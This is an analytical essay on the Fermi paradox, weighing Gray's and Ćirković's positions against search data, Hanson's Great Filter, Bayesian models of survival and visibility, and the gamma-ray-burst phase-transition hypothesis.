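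The same researchers attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow development of Earth's environment, including an atmosphere with enough oxygen. They offer this as a testable alternative to Carter's view and do not claim to have refuted it. If they are right, Ćirković's case is much stronger, because planets with a geological timetable like ours would develop technology after a similar delay, and the older ones should be ahead of us. On Carter's view, intelligence is very unlikely even on older planets, though extra time improves the odds. But removing a reason to think intelligence is rare does not show that it is common, and nobody has yet found a second planet on which to test this.

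Planet ages alone do little to settle the question. Crawford starts from nearly the same ages as Ćirković but ends up suspecting that one or more of the biological probabilities is very low.

### How much have we searched?

Even if the Galaxy has many civilizations, we may not have looked well enough to find them, and Gray supported this with figures for radio searches. Microwaves from 1 to 10 gigahertz pass easily through Earth's atmosphere. Surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 gigahertz of that range, or about 3 percent. A targeted search had covered 2 gigahertz, or about 22 percent, but only for 800 stars, which is fewer than one in a hundred million of the Galaxy's stars. Most surveys also observe each position for only minutes. If a beam swept past Earth for one minute a day, a ten-minute observation would have less than a 1 percent chance of catching it.

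Ćirković's reply does not address these figures. Wright made the same point in his review of the book, writing that we have hardly begun to search even for radio signals in a narrow band of frequencies, the kind most often sought since the 1960s. He added that a large project called Breakthrough Listen was starting to change this. He was especially puzzled that Ćirković was so sure we would have noticed a busy Galaxy, since the book treats detectability as crucial but impossible to quantify without a better theory. Ćirković even liked to quote the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's remark that nobody has found extraterrestrial civilizations because, in effect, nobody has searched for them.

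The searches have grown since, but Corbet's *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) still reports no definite detection of signals, artefacts or engineering. Crawford wrote in 2026 that in many respects we are far from having searched enough. He also gives an example of how little we can infer from radio silence. If a new civilization arose in the Galaxy every year and lasted a thousand years, about a thousand would exist today, but the nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, and our searches could easily have missed them all.

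In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) modelled the timing problem in more detail. Planets in their model move at random between four stages (no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age") and sometimes fall back to an earlier one. We can detect a civilization only if it was in its Space Age at the right time for its signal to reach us in the past 65 years. For a planet 300 light-years away, that means between 365 and 300 years ago. Even if habitable planets are common, the median chance that a signal would have reached us is under 42 percent. It is under 6 percent if planets typically take 4.5 billion years to reach the Space Age, as Earth did.

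These are medians over the parameter values Spahn and Teufl chose, so other ranges would give other results. Spahn and Teufl also assume we can detect signals only out to several hundred light-years. A sphere with a radius of 500 light-years contains about two million stars, a tiny fraction of those in the Galaxy. The model gives a good reason not to be surprised by 65 years without a signal, but it leaves out civilizations that spread and structures that outlast their builders.

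### Engineering on the scale of a galaxy

Ćirković instead appealed to searches for waste heat, which do not depend on anyone sending us a message. A civilization that used most of a galaxy's starlight would have to release the energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. On Kardashev's scale, a Type 1 civilization uses the energy available on a planet, Type 2 that of a star and Type 3 that of a galaxy. In the surveys Ćirković mentioned, astronomers looked for civilizations of Type 3 or close to it. One survey, by Griffith and colleagues in 2015, covered about 100,000 galaxies and found none that turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat.

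This is much better evidence than the radio searches provide, but only about civilizations that use an extraordinary amount of power. A Type 3 civilization would use more than 10²² times as much power as humanity, which stands at about 0.72 on a refined version of the scale. Wright helped run the survey that Griffith's paper reports, but he questioned the premise that some old civilizations would have grown so large.

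Corbet argues that technology reaches a plateau well below Type 2, and that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations, perhaps 100,000, with neither the means nor the motive for giant engineering. His evidence for a plateau, such as the fall in American energy use per person since 1979, is weak support for a limit that is supposed to hold everywhere and forever. His argument also requires every civilization to refrain from sending out self-replicating probes, or to stop them before they fill the Galaxy. He suggests two reasons they might do so, fear of what the probes might become and boredom with finding more of the same, but concedes that this may be the weakest part of his case.

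Sandberg, Drexler and Ord started from their estimate of a 52 percent chance of fewer than one civilization per galaxy, and estimated how much each kind of failed search, taken separately, should change it. The last column of the table gives the approximate probability of each observation before it was made, calculated with Bayes' theorem on the assumption that the observation would be certain if the Galaxy were nearly empty.

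| What we observe | Updated chance of fewer than one civilization per galaxy | Chance of the observation beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| No signals from about 1,000 stars | 53% | 98% |
| No civilization within about 59 light-years | 57% | 91% |
| No galaxy-scale engineering, if half of civilizations want it and 1% of those succeed | 66% | 79% |
| No settlement of our Galaxy, if settlement is feasible | 99.6% | 52% |

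None of these results is startling in their model. The absence of settlers is by far the most informative. This is Hart's observation, whose assumptions Gray attacked. If interstellar settlement is impossible, that row no longer counts, and the remaining evidence barely distinguishes an empty Galaxy from a quiet one. Ćirković could answer that the 52 percent is too high to begin with. He would then need an estimate of how often life begins, which his list of discoveries does not include.

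### Beyond our galaxy

If probes can cross a galaxy in a short time, they may cross the space between galaxies too. Kipping explores this possibility with a deliberately simple model in which self-spreading technology is occasionally launched from a galaxy, expands at a constant speed, and leaves each place it reaches unable to produce observers like us. The fraction of the universe filled by now is 1 − e^(−X), where X is the average number of launches that would have reached a given galaxy, including any from that galaxy itself. The volume a launch can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so a technology ten times as fast needs about a thousandth as many launches to fill the same fraction.

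If one galaxy in a million had ever launched an expansion at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now, assuming launches were possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If launches became possible only at 7.3 billion years, it would take one galaxy in 240,000. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

Our existence is weaker evidence against higher rates than these numbers make it seem. Observers can arise only in unfilled regions, so we would find ourselves in one even if 99.9 percent of the universe were full. Kipping acknowledges this and shows that the answer depends on a disputed choice about how to reason from our own existence. One approach gives more weight to theories on which more observers like us exist. In his model, this approach favours a universe about 63 percent full, because a very low launch rate implies few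 civilizations and a very high one leaves few places for them to arise.

The model also concerns only one kind of behaviour, not civilizations in general. If every galaxy had produced a thousand civilizations, there would be a billion in a million galaxies, and a single slow launch by one of them would be enough to fill half the universe. A mostly unfilled universe is easy to explain if life hardly ever begins, but if civilizations are common, either a barrier must stop practically all of them from expanding or almost all of them must choose not to.

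## What does the dispute change for estimates of humanity's survival?

If something has stopped almost every other civilization from spreading, it may stop ours too. Writers on the subject call such an obstacle the Great Filter, but neither Gray nor Ćirković uses the term in their exchange. Ćirković comes closest when he asks whether we would worry less about "Hart's problem" and cites Seth Baum's 2010 article *Is Humanity Doomed?* To see what their dispute means for our survival, we have to apply it to an argument other people developed.

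### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) observed that space near us looks dead. He listed nine steps to a civilization that visibly fills the universe: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and a "colonization explosion". As far as we can see, nothing among the billion trillion stars in our past universe has completed all nine, so at least one step must be much less likely than it looks. Biologists have plausible accounts in which the past steps were fairly easy, and technological optimists have plausible accounts in which the last step will be too. Hanson argued that these accounts cannot all be right, and that the easier it was to reach our stage, the worse our prospects probably are.

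We can't tell from the timing of events on Earth which steps were hardest. Hanson compared evolution to someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. This person will nearly always fail, but when they succeed, the last three locks take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although one is normally a hundred times as hard as another. Likewise, a step that took life half a billion years may have been moderately unlikely or almost impossible.

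Hanson suspected that most of the filter lies in biology. He estimated that nine hard biological steps, each with an expected time of about 30 billion years, could explain the silence if 1 percent of stars were suitable and civilizations like ours had a 1 percent chance of neither destroying themselves soon nor permanently banning colonization. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) show in *The Great Filter* that each biological step then has about a 1 percent chance of happening in the 0.3 billion years it took on Earth, so the eleven factors multiply to 10⁻²², or about one success among the 10²² stars of the observable universe. On these assumptions, humanity has only a 1 percent chance of avoiding both early self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonization, even though nearly all of the filter is in the past.

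In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) said he hoped our probes would find Mars sterile. If life had begun independently on two planets of one solar system, he argued, it must have begun on millions across the Galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the filter. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than microbes because they would rule out more of the past steps. As Hanson noted, we would learn little about how easily life begins if it had merely spread from one planet to the other.

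Bostrom also argued that most familiar dangers are too weak to be the filter. Asteroids and supervolcanoes would not destroy every civilization, and a collapse that sets a civilization back a few thousand years is a negligible delay. A better candidate is a technology that practically every advanced civilization discovers and that practically always destroys its discoverers. A barren Mars would give us some hope but no guarantee, since very improbable steps may lie both behind and ahead of us.

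Verendel and Häggström (2015) state the argument compactly in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*. Let *N* now stand for the number of planets that could support life, *p* for the chance that such a planet produces a civilization at our stage, and *q* for the chance that this civilization later becomes visible across space. The expected number of visible civilizations is *Npq*. We see none, so *Npq* is probably not much larger than 1. If it were 3, and civilizations arose independently, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing none.

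Suppose *N* is 10¹⁰, a plausible figure for the Galaxy. If *p* is 10⁻¹⁰, we should expect about one civilization at our stage, and *q* may be close to 1. If *p* is 10⁻², a hundred million planets have reached our stage, and *q* can be at most about 10⁻⁸.

Wilman and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of being destroyed within the next century. If every century carried that risk, the chance of surviving would fall to about one in a hundred million in 10,000 years, well before anyone could cross the Galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light.

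### Surviving without being seen

Gray's objections matter here because a civilization can survive and still remain invisible to us, so *q* is not the chance of survival. Neither Gray nor Ćirković worked out what this implies. Let *s* be the chance that a civilization at our stage survives, and *e* the chance that a survivor becomes visible. Then *q* = *s* × *e*, and the silence limits only the product.

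Ćirković's 2018 book groups the two together. According to Wilman and colleagues, it defines a late filter as anything that keeps a civilization from climbing Kardashev's scale of energy use once it has emerged. This includes catastrophes, which lower *s*, and "logistic" limits on growth, which lower *e* and need not kill anyone.

Gray questioned whether interstellar travel is feasible. If it isn't, *e* may be tiny. In the example with *p* at 10⁻², an *e* of 10⁻⁸ would explain the whole silence even if every civilization survived, and we could infer nothing about extinction from a small *q*. Hanson anticipated this, writing that if travel between the stars were effectively impossible, we would have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the Solar System at any substantial speed.

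It is not enough for spreading to be difficult, however. If one survivor in a thousand managed to spread visibly, *s* could still be no higher than about 10⁻⁵. Bostrom made the same point against the idea that civilizations prefer to stay at home, since a single expansionist one could fill the Galaxy. A physical obstacle is a better explanation than a preference because it would apply to every civilization.

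We don't know whether there is such an obstacle, so we have to weigh both cases. Suppose that many civilizations have reached our stage, and that they either usually survive or almost never do, with even odds before we look at the sky. Suppose also that survivors are visible if travel is feasible and invisible if it is not. The silence then excludes only the combination in which travel is feasible and civilizations usually survive. How bad the news is depends on how confident we were about travel:

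| Chance that interstellar travel is feasible | Chance that civilizations usually survive, given the silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

Doubt about *p* weakens the result further. If there is also an even chance that hardly any civilizations have reached our stage, the 9 percent in the last row rises to 35 percent.

Gray's complaint about incomplete searches also loosens the limit on *q*. If our searches would have detected only one in a thousand visible civilizations, *Npq* could be about 1,000, and the highest possible *q* in the example would rise from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, which is still dismal. For the limit to approach 1, our searches would have to miss all but one in a hundred million visible civilizations.

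The incompleteness of radio searches probably matters for some radio signals. Even if one suitable planet in a hundred had a civilization that was transmitting now, we should expect only about one among the 800 stars of the targeted search that Gray mentioned. But incomplete radio searches hardly matter for civilizations that colonize. Wilman and colleagues answer critics who say the search has barely begun by arguing that Hanson's last step is a colonization explosion, which we would have noticed by now. Their answer works only if interstellar travel is feasible, so Gray's two objections are much stronger together than apart. If nobody can travel between stars, we could know of other civilizations only by their signals and engineering, and we have hardly looked for most of those.

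Ćirković's broader version of the paradox is supposed to answer this objection, since the Great Silence covers every kind of trace. It succeeds only to the extent that we could detect survivors that stayed at home. If one in a thousand built something there that we would have noticed from anywhere in the Galaxy, *s* could again be at most about 10⁻⁵. But the surveys of other galaxies that Ćirković cites cannot supply such a figure. A civilization could hardly use the energy of a whole galaxy without leaving its own star, so if travel is infeasible, these surveys should find nothing however many civilizations survive. Searches for engineering around single stars would be more relevant, though Hanson conceded that large structures might be impossible, or that the best designs might leave a star looking natural.

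Civilizations may also have good reasons to stay small. Wilman and colleagues calculate that if human energy use kept growing by 2.6 percent a year, the waste heat would begin to warm Earth directly by 2250. They suggest that any long-lasting civilization may need a stable population and stable energy use, and that the difficulty of achieving this could be a late filter. A civilization that got through this filter would be hard to detect even though it had survived.

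Renaming the paradox changes none of these numbers, so the answer to Ćirković's question about "Hart's problem" is no. The disputed premises, however, determine whether the highest survival chance compatible with the silence in the example is one in a hundred million or close to certainty. The names can still confuse readers, because Hanson used "Great Silence" for the fact that extraterrestrials have not substantially colonized Earth. That is much closer to what Gray called the Hart–Tipler argument than to what Ćirković means by the term.

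### Would finding life be bad news?

Verendel and Häggström used Bayes' theorem to test Bostrom's claim about Mars. They split *p* into the chance that life begins and the chance that simple life leads to a civilization like ours. They had to choose a prior, a distribution of belief over these two chances and *q* before considering any evidence. They did not count our own existence as evidence about *p*, since all observers find that they have evolved, but they noted that this choice is disputed.

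If each probability has an independent uniform prior between 0 and 1, the silence lowers the expected value of *q*, and finding primitive life on one planet would lower it much further. Both also lower it under a prior that gives equal weight to every power of ten down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. These results support Hanson and Bostrom's argument that if the early steps turn out to be easy, only the later ones are left to explain the silence.

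Verendel and Häggström's last prior, which sets all three chances equal, reversed the result. It is an extreme case of a broader idea: perhaps some universes are generally hospitable to complexity and others generally barren, in which case the three chances should rise and fall together. Under this prior, finding life is evidence that all three chances, including *q*, are higher than we thought.

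Under the reversal, discovering life would improve the outlook but leave it terrible. If the three chances are equal and their product is no more than about 1/*N*, each must be small. With *N* at 10²², this prior gives an expected *q* of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after the silence alone and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ after the discovery of life. Verendel and Häggström considered the prior too extreme to be a very good choice, although they showed that the reversal persists when a little of the even prior is mixed in. It is also hard to see why the chemistry of the first cells should be closely tied to a civilization's chances of avoiding nuclear war, as the prior assumes.

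The silence should mostly lower our estimate of how often life begins, as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued, because we are far more uncertain about that than about how long civilizations last. This is a better reason not to take the silence as a sign that humanity is doomed. But if Mills and colleagues are right that none of the steps to humanity was improbable, *p* goes up and the limit on *q* gets tighter.

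Telescopes may eventually help to locate the filter. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, considered surveys of other planets for signs of life, such as oxygen together with methane, and signs of technology, such as industrial gases or waste heat. They interpreted the possible findings as follows:

| Finding | Likely place of the filter |
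|---|---|
| Life and technology are both common | In our past, or there is no filter |
| Life is common but technology is absent | In our recent past or near future |
| Simple biospheres are much more common than complex ones | Between the origin of life and complex biospheres |

The first row seems to contradict Hanson, who thought that signals from extraterrestrials would be bad news, but both views are reasonable because survival (*s*) and expansion (*e*) are separate. If we found many planets where technology had lasted a long time, we would know that *s* is not tiny, so a small *e* would have to explain the lack of colonization. That would be good news about survival but bad news about expansion, which was Hanson's concern. Finding a planet that had only just reached our stage would be evidence for a higher *p*, but it would not be reassuring about *s* or *e*.

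We would learn much less from finding nothing. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that if a telescope examined 60 potentially habitable planets and found no life, we could be 95 percent confident that at most 5 percent of such planets have it. This limit is far too weak to distinguish a *p* of 10⁻² from one of 10⁻¹⁰. They also derive an upper limit of 64 percent for the share of inhabited planets with detectable technology, but only by assuming that life is as common as the 5 percent limit allows. If none of the 60 planets is inhabited, the survey provides no information about how often life leads to detectable technology.

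### Ćirković's own answer

In his 2009 review, Ćirković wrote that we are certain to learn something about humanity's future from the correct solution to the paradox. He reasoned from the Copernican assumption that Earth is typical, which implies that older biospheres show, on average, what ours will become. If most civilizations have destroyed themselves, we are overwhelmingly likely to do the same. If natural disasters have killed them, such disasters must be more frequent than Earth's history suggests, and we have survived by luck. He called this "mirroring", and saw it as the reason Hanson and Bostrom hope that Earth is unique.

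Calling the mirroring "certain" is too strong. We can learn about our own future from other civilizations if many have reached our stage and then met a common fate. If hardly any have reached it, there is no common fate to learn from. That removes one reason for alarm, but it does not make us safe, as Bostrom said of a Great Filter in our past. If our searches have missed other civilizations, we cannot infer from the silence what became of them.

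Ćirković resisted an early filter because it makes Earth exceptional. He criticized Rare Earth theorists for changing one feature of the Solar System while holding the rest fixed, and cited simulations in which giant planets like Jupiter, which supposedly shield against comets, often increase the number of impacts. He also argued that if life had only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of arising naturally, even in good conditions, a creationist could reply that a miracle is more likely, because nobody can rationally be that sure that there are no supernatural causes.

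This objection has some force against a *p* of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, unless the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. But *p* doesn't have to be that low for there to be an early filter. A *p* of 10⁻¹⁰ would leave about one civilization in the Galaxy.

Ćirković rejected universal self-destruction for failing the test of non-exclusivity, since social and political developments on different planets are very unlikely to be correlated. He also took our survival for more than sixty years with nuclear weapons as "at least a vague Bayesian argument" against the idea that civilizations destroy themselves as soon as they discover nuclear power. The first objection works against nuclear war, which depends on politics, but it is weaker against Bostrom's candidate, a technology that nearly every civilization discovers and none survives. Because the laws of physics are the same everywhere, such a technology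 could destroy many civilizations even if their politics were uncorrelated.

Ćirković preferred a "phase transition", which James Annis had proposed in 1999. In this hypothesis, gamma-ray bursts repeatedly destroyed or set back life on many planets across large regions of the Galaxy at nearly the same time. As the bursts became rarer, life had longer to develop between them. We live at about the time when the gaps have become long enough for civilizations to develop, so the others are roughly as advanced as we are, and civilizations will fill the Galaxy over the next 1 to 100 million years. This means giving up gradualism and accepting that we live in a special epoch, which Ćirković considered "by far the lowest price" among the solutions.

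In Verendel and Häggström's notation, the phase transition makes *p* small only for now, since few planets have had time to reach our stage. So *q* can be close to 1 even if life is common, and finding microbes on Mars would be no cause for alarm. Ćirković could therefore be optimistic about both SETI and humanity's future. Haqq-Misra and colleagues point out that the hypothesis would also fit a survey that found plenty of life but no technology.

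For this explanation to work, the bursts have to be very thorough. Wilman and colleagues report an estimate that catastrophic bursts hit Earth about once per billion years when it formed, and about 0.2 times per billion years now. Each burst is a narrow beam, so it would take several to reset a large continuous region, and Wilman and colleagues call for new simulations to test whether the decline is steep enough. Even at the higher rate, if the hits were random, about 2 percent of planets would go 4 billion years without one, or nearly 200 million out of ten billion. Ćirković admitted that pockets of old habitable planets might remain. If civilizations arise as readily as he believed, some of those planets should have produced one long ago, and a single civilization could have filled the Galaxy, unless interstellar travel is infeasible.
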